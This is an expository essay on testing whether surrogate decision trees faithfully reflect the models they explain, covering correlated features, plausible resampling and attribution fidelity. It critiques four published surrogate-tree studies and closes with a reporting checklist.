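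Hooker and Mentch show the effect in a simulation with ten features. The true output is a weighted sum of the features, so the correct ranking is known. The first five features have a weight of 1, and the others have weights of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. When all ten features were independent, shuffling ranked them correctly for a random forest, a neural network and a linear model. When the first two features had a correlation of 0.9, shuffling ranked them above the other three with a weight of 1, and often above the feature with a weight of 1.2, for the forest and the network. This didn't happen for the linear model, which extrapolates using the same linear function it fits to the data.

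A smaller simulation shows where the error comes from. The output depends on *x*₁ alone, and *x*₂ has a correlation of 0.9 with *x*₁. In a forest trained on 200 such cases, *x*₂ correctly has no effect on predictions where there are data. In the empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low, each tree bases its prediction on training cases from one end of the data or the other, and *x*₂ helps determine which end. Shuffling moves many records into those corners, so *x*₂ appears to matter.

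The objection is weaker when the aim is to learn about the forest, because its output does change when *x*₂ changes in the corners. But a surrogate tree that split only on *x*₁ would match the forest well on real cases and less well on independent draws. An analyst who saw this difference would correctly report *x*₂ as an omitted feature, even though the omission might not affect any real case.

Hooker and Mentch recommend training the model again without the feature, or drawing new values of the feature that fit the rest of the record. An auditor usually can't retrain the model. Retraining also tests whether some model could predict well without the feature, rather than whether the audited model uses it. In their example of hourly bicycle rentals, temperature ranked as important when they shuffled it, but as quite unimportant when they shuffled it and trained a new forest. The new forest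 could presumably get much of the same information from other columns, such as the season, so its result doesn't show that the original forest made no use of temperature.

They acknowledge that all of their alternatives underrate correlated features. The most reliable check they know of is to remove or shuffle correlated features in pairs and then retrain.

### Keeping to plausible cases

For numerical features, Borgonovo and colleagues offer a way to draw new values that fit the rest of the record. Suppose the analyst wants new values for debts, which tend to rise with income:

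1. Replace every value in the file by a normal score according to its rank, so that a middling income becomes 0 and a very high one becomes about 2.
2. Predict each applicant's debt score from the scores of the other features.
3. Shuffle the prediction errors among the applicants, and add them back to the predictions.
4. Convert the new debt scores back into amounts of money.

An applicant with a high income then gets debts somewhat above or below what is usual for that income, rather than the debts of a randomly chosen applicant. The last step keeps every amount within the range of the data. In a test on two features with a correlation of 0.95, the new points stayed inside the cloud of real points. Shuffling the errors without converting to normal scores left some points outside it.

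They prove that the new records follow the same distribution as the real ones if the dependence between the features is a Gaussian copula, which roughly means that the normal scores together follow a multi-dimensional bell curve. Real files may not meet this condition. The method also doesn't suit yes-or-no columns, where the analyst can instead borrow a value from an applicant who matches on the other features.

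A surrogate tree has the same fidelity on new records as on the real ones if both sets have the same distribution. For example, redrawing each applicant's job from applicants with the same payment record leaves the one-split tree's R² at 0.91. An analyst who looked only for a fall in fidelity would therefore miss that the tree ignores the job entry. She has to compare each record with its altered copy. Wherever the job entry changes, the model's score changes by 0.4 and the tree's score stays the same.

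Another option is to draw the features independently and discard any record that has no real counterpart. In the lending file, all 16 possible combinations of the four yes-or-no features occur among the 1,000 real applicants, and the rarest occurs five times, so the analyst discards nothing. The R² of 0.35 therefore describes kinds of people the lender sees, but in different proportions from those among its real applicants. With numerical features, she has to decide how close a drawn record must be to a real one to count as a match, and she should report her choice.

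She should report both figures, along with how often one feature occurs without the other. For the lending tree, she might write: "R² is 0.91 for last year's applicants and 0.35 when payment record and job vary independently. One in ten real applicants has only one of the two."

Sometimes no plausible record separates the two features. The tree may then describe well how the model treats current applicants, but it gives no evidence about which feature the model uses. That might matter if the population changes. If payments and job agreed for only 70% of applicants, with each still true for half of them, the one-split tree's RMSE would rise from 0.13 to 0.21.

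### Agreement in predictions, attributions and mechanisms

Comparing how two models respond to the same alteration is a stricter test than comparing their outputs, and it can find every kind of omission. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), a group at Meta, develop a version of this test for language models. They ask whether researchers can learn about a closed model, available only through a company's interface, by studying an open one whose internals anyone can inspect. Their surrogate is another model that might work in a similar way, rather than one trained to copy the target.

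They start with questions that have two possible answers. A model's log-odds for a question *x* are

ℓ(*x*) = log P(yes) − log P(no),

which is positive if the model favours "yes". They then define agreement at several levels:

- **Prediction fidelity** is the squared correlation (*r*²) between the two models' log-odds across all the questions.
- **Attribution fidelity** is the squared correlation between the changes in log-odds when the researchers delete the same piece of text from both models' inputs. The change, ℓ(*x*) − ℓ(*x* without the piece), is the piece's attribution.
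- **Mechanistic fidelity** is agreement between the models' internal responses to those deletions, or between their attention patterns, which record how much weight a model gives each part of the text as it processes it.

A further measure checks whether the internals of the open model predict the attributions of the other.

The experiment compared 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. The main test used 3,270 prompts from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. These prompts contained 27,516 deletable pieces, mostly sentences. The experiment excluded the Claude and GPT-5 families because their interfaces don't provide the necessary probabilities, so the closed models it tested are older ones such as GPT-4o. The table gives the median across pairs of models.

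| BoolQ prompts | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All, deleting sentences | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", and both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", and both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |
| All, deleting single words | 0.719 | 0.168 |

The top row suggests that models giving the same answer often rely on different features. The score of 0.451 is well above chance, which was 0.175 with shuffled attributions, and well below the best possible, which was at least 0.913 with repeated runs. The same ordering held in 360 of 385 comparisons across all the tests.

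The middle rows weaken that conclusion. Two competent models both give high log-odds to true statements and low log-odds to false ones, which alone produces a high correlation. Most of the gap disappears among questions with the same correct answer, and it reverses among questions that both models got right. Chlenski and colleagues treat the reversal as a diagnostic rather than a main result, because selecting those questions also narrows the range of log-odds. On the evidence of this table, pooling inflates prediction fidelity, but attribution fidelity isn't always the lower of the two.

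The internal comparisons suggest there is no easy shortcut. Attention patterns were very similar across the open models (median *r*² of 0.904), but they barely predicted attributions (0.002). Deleting a piece of text shifted the models' internal states by similar amounts (0.843), but the direction of the shift, towards "yes" or "no", was much less similar (0.201).

#### What carries over to trees

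An analyst can calculate attribution fidelity for a surrogate tree by switching feature values instead of deleting text. For the one-split lending tree, she switches each of the four features in each of the 1,000 records and notes how the tree's output and the model's output change.

| Feature switched | Change in the model's score | Change in the tree's score |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payments | 0.5 | 0.82 |
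| Steady job | 0.4 | 0 |
| Savings | 0.1 | 0 |
| Home ownership | 0 | 0 |

The squared correlation over all 4,000 pairs of movements, counting rises as positive and falls as negative, is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.16 + 0.01) = 0.60, compared with 0.91 for the scores themselves. For the tree that uses both payments and job, it's 0.98.

The correlation ignores scale, so it doesn't penalise the tree for exaggerating the effect of payments by 0.32. That makes sense when comparing two language models, whose log-odds may have different ranges. But an analyst trains a surrogate to reproduce the model's own scores, so she should compare the sizes of the movements directly, as the table does.

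Pooled figures are inflated here too. Of the 1,000 lending applicants, 900 score at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. Any feature that separates these two clusters will give a high R², whether or not the model uses it.

Measuring attribution fidelity also reveals the omitted features that breaking correlations did not. In the income-and-debts example, switching the debts entry reverses the model's decision for all 400 applicants with sufficient income but never changes the tree's. As with contrasts, it's better to calculate attribution fidelity for each leaf.

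Chlenski and colleagues found similar unevenness in a case study of GPT-4o, with the open model Qwen 2.5-14B as its surrogate. In the third of prompts where one sentence supported Qwen's answer most strongly, Qwen identified GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a simple count of shared words and 29% for chance. In the remaining prompts, Qwen's rate was only 47%. Choosing prompts on which Qwen was more confident didn't improve its rate. By analogy, a very high or low score at a tree leaf doesn't necessarily mean the tree has the right features there.

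Chlenski and colleagues acknowledge that deleting text can produce strange inputs, so the objection about impossible records also applies to their test. They suggest trying changes that preserve the text's meaning, which is similar to drawing plausible values.

Surrogate trees have no real equivalent of mechanistic fidelity. An outside analyst can't see the opaque model's internals, and even if she could, she would probably find nothing that corresponded to a sequence of yes-or-no tests. Evidence from altered records can support the claim that a tree and a model respond to the same features, but not the claim that the model checks the payment record first and then the job.

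### Conditions that a decision does not need

A tree can also split on features that the model ignores. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) distinguishes two kinds of definitions of faithfulness. Some require an explanation to find every important feature (no false negatives), and others require it to mark unimportant features as unimportant (no false positives). Omitted features are false negatives. If a surrogate splits on home ownership, which the lending model ignores, that feature is a false positive.

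A subtler false positive occurs even in a tree that copies its model perfectly, because the path to a leaf can include conditions that make no difference to the decision there. In the guarantor example, a three-level tree reproduces the model exactly, with these rules:

- Missed payments: refuse.
- Clean record, 21 or over: approve.
- Clean record, under 21, guarantor: approve.
- Clean record, under 21, no guarantor: refuse.

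Being under 21 appears in the third rule but didn't help the applicant, since the model approves everyone with a clean record and a guarantor. The clean record in the fourth rule didn't contribute to the refusal, because the model refuses young applicants without a guarantor whatever their record.

Hong, Lee and colleagues explain why this happens in *Relevance-Aware Rule* (2026). Every leaf inherits all the conditions above it, whether or not they support its decision. The share of approvals in a node is the weighted average of the shares in its two branches, so a split that raises the share in one branch must lower it in the other. The model approves 98% of applicants with a clean record, but only 50% of those who are also under 21. The path to the third leaf therefore includes a condition that made approval less likely.

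They also prove a rule for removing some of these conditions safely. Suppose one branch of a split ends immediately in an "approve" leaf, and the other leads through further splits to another "approve" leaf. The rule for the deeper leaf doesn't need the condition at that split, because an applicant who meets all the other conditions reaches one of the two leaves and is approved either way. If a path contains several such conditions, the analyst can delete them all at once. In the guarantor tree, this removes "under 21" from the third rule and "clean record" from the fourth.

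Unnecessary conditions are common in decision trees. In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) found them almost everywhere they looked, including in textbook trees and in trees that algorithms had optimised to be small. They also proved that for some functions even the smallest possible tree has paths arbitrarily longer than the decision requires. They worry about medical uses, where an unnecessary condition could distract a physician from the symptoms that matter.

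Hong and colleagues measured how much several methods could remove from six-level trees on eight data sets. Their second method is looser than the safe rule. It deletes conditions that point away from the leaf's decision if the share of training cases with that decision stays within a set tolerance. The table gives the averages for CART trees.

| Method | Rules shortened | Share of all conditions removed | Test cases with conflicting rules |
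|---|---|---|---|
| Safe rule, Hong and colleagues | 30% | 9% | 0 |
| Exact logical test, Izza and colleagues | 40% | 11% | 0 |
| Tolerance method, Hong and colleagues | 71% | 27% | 2% |
| Quinlan's procedure from 1987 | 98% | 64% | 55% |

A conflict occurs when a case satisfies two shortened rules that give different decisions. The tolerance method raised average accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, but the researchers chose the tolerance for each data set on condition that average accuracy didn't fall and conflicts stayed under 5%. This partly guaranteed the accuracy and conflict results, so they are weaker evidence than the zeros for the safe rule, which follow from the proof.

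These trees were trained on real outcomes, but the safe rule depends only on a tree's shape, so it applies equally to a surrogate that copies a model's decisions. The rule rarely helps with a surrogate that copies scores, because two leaves seldom give exactly the same score.

All of these methods test a condition against the tree's decisions, not the opaque model's. Suppose a split on age leads to two "approve" leaves, but the model approves 95% of the older applicants and only 60% of the younger ones. Removing the age condition wouldn't change the tree's decision, but the shortened rule would hide this difference in approval rates. Before publishing a shortened rule, the analyst should check the model's outputs for the cases it newly covers. When she drops "under 21" from the third guarantor rule, the rule extends to 240 older applicants with a clean record and a guarantor, and the model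 approves all of them.

Shortening doesn't detect features that the tree uses and the model ignores. In the preferred-customer example, the one-split tree tests only for the mark, which the model ignores. Each path has a single condition, so it can't be shortened.

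## Judging a published surrogate tree

A reviewer usually has the paper but not the model, so she has to judge from the methods and results whether the tree and the model use the same features. Four recent studies, of obesity, heart failure, coronary disease and gym members' satisfaction, show how much she can tell from a paper alone. They are examples of practice, too few to show how common any fault is.

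### Obesity in US counties

*An interpretable machine learning model of cross-sectional U.S. county-level obesity prevalence* (Allen, 2023) predicted the share of adults with obesity in 3,142 counties from 64 features covering health, behaviour, medical care, income and housing. Allen split the counties into two halves and trained a random forest of 1,000 trees on each. Each forest explained almost 80% of the variance in the half it hadn't seen.

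Allen then trained a surrogate tree on the forest's predictions. The tree has nine leaves and uses four of the 64 features. It splits on physical inactivity at the root and again lower down. It predicts the most obesity where at least 34% of adults are inactive and at least 16% have diabetes, and the least where under 18% are inactive and under 15% smoke.

The tree shares 75.7% of the variance in the forest predictions, with an average error of 1.5 percentage points. That is close to the forests' own average error in predicting actual obesity, which was 1.4 points. The tree explains 65.1% of the variance in actual obesity. Allen reports fidelity and accuracy separately, which many papers don't, but doesn't say whether either figure comes from held-out counties. It's also unclear whether the tree was fitted to one forest, the other, or a combination.

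#### The missing features

Allen ranks the forests' features by how much splitting on each one reduced the squared error. Inactivity, diabetes and smoking come first, and all three are in the tree. This is better support than the H2O guide offered for its credit tree, because the ranking comes from the forests themselves rather than a second surrogate.

The ranking lists ten features and the tree has four, so the tree omits at least six of the ten most important features. Some of these omissions may not be serious. Allen also plotted accumulated local effects, which come from a kind of intervention test. The method divides a feature's values into narrow bands. For the counties in each band, it changes the feature's value from one edge of the band to the other, keeps their other features fixed, and averages the change in the prediction. Adding up these averages gives a curve for the feature's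 whole range.

The curves for inactivity, diabetes and smoking all rose. The curve for the share of adults without health insurance fell, but only at the low end of its range. The other six curves were fairly flat. Allen names three of the tree's four features in the text and shows the fourth only in a diagram. Unless the fourth is the uninsured share, that share is the clearest omission.

#### Why they might be missing

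Pruning is one likely reason. Allen first grew the tree without limits, and cross-validation then favoured a size penalty of 0.001, which gave a tree nine levels deep. Allen found that tree hard to interpret and raised the penalty to 0.01, which removes a branch unless its splits explain, on average, at least 1% of the root variance each. Allen discloses this choice, but the published tree therefore lacks some of the structure in the forest predictions. The easiest check would be to list the features that appear only in the nine-level tree.

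Masking could also play a part. Allen dropped one feature from every pair with a correlation above 0.90, but a 1% rule can still remove a feature whose correlation with another is just below that. Suppose the lending model gave a steady job a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.4, and the job's correlation with the payment record were 0.9. After the root split on payments, a split on the job would explain 0.8% of the root variance in each branch, and a split on savings just over 1%. The pruned tree would keep savings and drop the job, although the job changes the score twice as much as savings do.

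The forests were less prone to masking than the tree because they considered only eight of the 64 features at a time. In the first round of training, every feature had the same chance of selection, so inactivity was missing from seven draws in eight. Later rounds drew important features more often, which would have narrowed the difference without removing it.

A third explanation fits the curve for the uninsured share better. The model's predictions may change with the share only in counties where few adults are uninsured, so a split on the share would gain little across the whole country, as with the guarantor rule for applicants under 21.

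The six flat curves are harder to interpret. A feature that ranks highly in a forest can have a flat average effect because its influence is small, or because an interaction makes it raise predictions in some counties and lower them in others.

Node profiles could separate these explanations if an analyst combined them with intervention tests on the forests.

| Explanation | What the profiles would show |
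|---|---|
| Masking | A split on the feature nearly matches the chosen split at some node, and changing the feature alone moves the forest's predictions |
| Pruning | Changing the feature has a modest effect in most leaves, and the nine-level tree uses it |
| Influence on a small group | Changing the feature has a clear effect in one or two leaves and almost none elsewhere |
| Interaction | The same change raises predictions for some counties and lowers them for others |
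| No real influence | Counties in a leaf differ in their predictions, but changing the feature moves none of them |

More than one row can apply to the same feature. Changing each of the 60 unused features once in every county's record would take 188,520 predictions, which is a small job for an ordinary computer. The county data are public and Allen published the analysis script, so someone else could run this test.

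#### Conclusions from absence

An earlier study that Allen discusses, by Scheinker, Valencia and Rodriguez, provides some indirect evidence of masking. It left out inactivity, diabetes and smoking because of concerns about cause and effect. Social and demographic features looked more important there than in Allen's forests, and the model explained 66% of the variance, compared with 79% for Allen's. This resembles the test of removing a feature and growing the tree again. It suggests that social features carry much of the same information about obesity as the omitted features. It doesn't show that Allen's forests use the social features, because the earlier researchers trained a different model on an earlier release of the data.

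Allen treats the lower importance of those features in the new study as a correction. That may be right, but a forest that includes inactivity as a feature could also credit inactivity with information it shares with income or education.

Allen also writes that the data included a food environment index, but that it didn't predict obesity. Because the published ranking stops at ten features, a reader can't tell whether the index came 11th or 64th, or how it affects the forests' predictions. Allen's conclusion about the index needs an intervention test more than any other in the paper.

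The paper's main finding is better supported. The importance ranking, the effect curves and the tree all point to inactivity, diabetes and smoking, so the forests very probably rely on them. The tree adds little evidence about the 60 features it doesn't use. The paper's limitations cover self-reported data and causation, but not these unused features.

### What the other papers report

*Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in HFpEF* (Santana, Katayama et al., 2026) builds surrogate trees for models that predict which heart-failure patients will benefit from a drug. *Enhanced machine learning and hybrid ensemble approaches for Coronary Heart Disease prediction* (Wanyonyi, Morris et al., 2025) builds one for a model that combines several others. *Machine learning prediction of customer satisfaction in fitness centres* (Alonso Dos Santos, García Fernández et al., 2026) uses the same method to explain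 a model that predicts whether gym members are satisfied.

| Study | Reported fidelity | Compared with | Held-out cases? | Absent features discussed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen | 75.7% of variance | Forest predictions | Not stated | No |
| Santana and colleagues | R² from 0.540 to 0.665 | Model's predicted benefit | Not stated; the trees learned from all the training patients | No |
| Wanyonyi and colleagues | "High", without a figure | Combined model's predictions | Not stated | Not in the account of the tree |
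| Alonso Dos Santos and colleagues | 0.929 accuracy | Unclear | Not stated | No, but they warn about correlated features |

### Heart failure

Santana and colleagues studied a type of heart failure in which the heart still pumps out a normal share of its blood with each beat. They trained a separate model on data from each of four drug trials. Each model predicts how much more a patient will improve on the drug than on a placebo.

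These models are weighted sums, so their formulas are readable, but dozens of weights are hard to use at the bedside, which is why Santana and colleagues built the trees. A tree three levels deep can use at most seven features, so it must omit most of the influential features of a model with dozens of weights.

A reviewer can check the trees directly using the published weights. The researchers put all the features on a common scale, so each weight is the change in predicted benefit when its feature rises by one standard deviation. The table lists features that have one of the five largest weights but don't appear in the paper's description of the tree.

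| Trial and drug | R² | Root of the tree | Features with large weights that the description doesn't mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPCAT, spironolactone | 0.665 | Diabetes | Very poor kidney function (largest weight), blood urea nitrogen |
| NEAT-HFpEF, isosorbide mononitrate | 0.642 | Insulin use | Crackles in the lungs, systolic blood pressure, an extra heart sound |
| INDIE-HFpEF, inorganic nitrite | 0.587 | Blood urea nitrogen | Pressure in the neck veins, diuretic dose, diastolic blood pressure, glucose |
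| RELAX, sildenafil | 0.540 | Oedema or diabetes | Stage of kidney disease, C-reactive protein, very poor kidney function, a leaking aortic valve |

In the NEAT-HFpEF model, pulse pressure has the largest weight and insulin use only ties for fourth, yet insulin use is at the root of the tree and pulse pressure comes second.

The spironolactone tree could mislead a doctor. The leaf with the most predicted harm, an effect of −0.57, holds patients with diabetes who take oral diabetes drugs and have a creatinine clearance of 71.9 or less. Creatinine clearance measures kidney function, and lower values are worse. A doctor might conclude that the model predicts more harm from the drug as kidney function worsens. But the model has a separate entry for a clearance below 30, which has the largest weight of all, 0.110, and raises the predicted benefit.

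The leaf-size rule may explain why the tree omits this entry. Santana and colleagues required every leaf to hold at least 5% of patients. If clearance were normally distributed with the means and standard deviations they report for patients on spironolactone, about 4% of patients would be below 30, too few for a leaf of their own. A yes-or-no entry true of 4% of patients has a standard deviation of about 0.2, so switching only this entry would raise the predicted effect by more than 0.5, about half the distance between the tree's lowest and highest leaves. A real patient with such poor kidney function would also have a lower clearance figure, which the model weighs separately, so the net effect could be smaller.

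The sildenafil tree has a more basic problem. The text puts oedema (swelling from excess fluid) at its root, but the diagram's caption puts diabetes there, with a leaking mitral valve and smoking lower down. According to the paper's table of variables, the sildenafil model uses none of those three. Either the caption is right and the tree splits on features the model doesn't use, or the text is right and the caption describes some other tree. A reader can't tell which tree has the R² of 0.540.

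The paper also reports that the trees agree with the model on whether a patient's predicted benefit is high or low in 77.6% to 82.3% of cases. If the cutoff is the median, as it is elsewhere in the paper, guessing would agree 50% of the time. The trees would classify about one patient in five differently from the model. A simple calculator using the full formula would give the model's exact answer, so it would serve a doctor better than any of these trees.

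### Coronary disease

Wanyonyi and colleagues trained their models on answers to a large US health survey. Their surrogate tree splits first on physical activity, which they take to show that activity is "the most influential factor" in separating people by risk. But their ranking by Shapley values puts age first and physical activity second. Difficulty walking ranks fourth, but their account of the tree doesn't mention it. People who have difficulty walking are often inactive and in poor general health, and the tree uses both of those features, so it is reasonable to suspect that they mask difficulty walking.

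A reviewer can't check a claim of "high" fidelity without a number. She also needs to know which cases it was measured on, because the researchers added invented cases to the data. Only 9.4% of the people surveyed reported heart disease, so the researchers balanced the groups with SMOTE, a method that creates extra cases by picking points between similar real ones. The survey had 23,893 people with heart disease and 229,787 without, so equalising the groups took 205,894 invented cases. These made up about 90% of all the disease cases and 45% of the whole file, from which the researchers drew a sample of 9,789.

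Inventing cases this way can also affect which features matter. The survey codes physical activity as 1 for yes and 0 for no, so a case invented between an active person and an inactive one gets a fraction, such as 0.4. Unless the researchers rounded these values, a fraction would identify a record as invented, and every invented record is a disease case. A model could learn this pattern, and a faithful surrogate would copy it. There's no direct evidence that this pattern put physical activity at the root, and the researchers list SMOTE among the study's limitations. But before accepting any claim about the root, a reviewer should ask for the tree's fidelity on the original survey records and for a second tree grown on those records.

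### Satisfaction in fitness centres

Alonso Dos Santos and colleagues surveyed 10,368 members of Spanish gyms and trained a random forest to predict which of them were satisfied. They report that their surrogate tree achieved "0.929 accuracy in predicting the target class", but they don't say whether the target was the forest's prediction or the member's actual answer.

The other results suggest that the tree's figure measures agreement with the forest's predictions. The forest was the best of the five models and matched members' real answers 88.9% of the time on test data. A small tree trained to copy it would be unlikely to do better. The figure could also be accuracy on the training data, which would overstate the tree's performance. If it does measure agreement with the forest, it needs a baseline. The forest's error rates imply that it classed about 62% of test members as satisfied,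 so a tree that called everyone satisfied would agree with it about 62% of the time.

The researchers also trained a surrogate forest and ranked its features. The gym's overall environment came first, followed by trust in employees, equipment quality, short waiting times, safe equipment and interior design. Their description of the tree mentions environment, waiting times, trust and the complementary facilities, but not equipment quality, which ranked third in the forest. The researchers advise managers to maintain equipment quality, but a manager who saw only the tree might spend the money on something else.

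Masking could easily explain this. Members who like a gym's overall environment probably also like its equipment, and the researchers removed features only when their correlation exceeded 0.8. They warn that correlation can spread importance across related features, which is more caution than the other three papers show, but they apply the warning to the importance scores and not to features missing from the tree. Shuffling the equipment ratings in the original forest's inputs would be a better test than the ranking, which comes from another surrogate.

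The minimum node size rules out some findings in advance. Each node had to hold at least 500 members, but the survey included only 311 people over 60 and 249 who went to the gym less than once a week. Neither group could have had its own leaf, however much the forest's predictions for it differed from those for other members.

### A checklist for reports

Before a reviewer accepts a surrogate tree as evidence about a model, the report should contain:

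1. The exact model that the tree copied, and whether it copied scores or decisions.
2. A fidelity figure from held-out real cases, with the measure, the population and a simple baseline. Accuracy against true outcomes belongs in a separate figure.
3. The fidelity and number of cases in each leaf.
4. A list of every feature on offer, marked as used or unused by the tree, and of any that the researchers removed beforehand.
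5. The change in the model's output when each feature changes alone, beside the change in the tree's. If the model is a weighted sum, its weights supply the first half.
6. For each unused feature with a sizeable effect, the leaves where it matters and the likely reason the tree leaves it out.
7. The features that appear in a larger tree and in trees grown from fresh samples.
8. Separate wording for "the tree doesn't use this feature" and "the model doesn't use this feature", with a direct test of the model behind every claim of the second kind.
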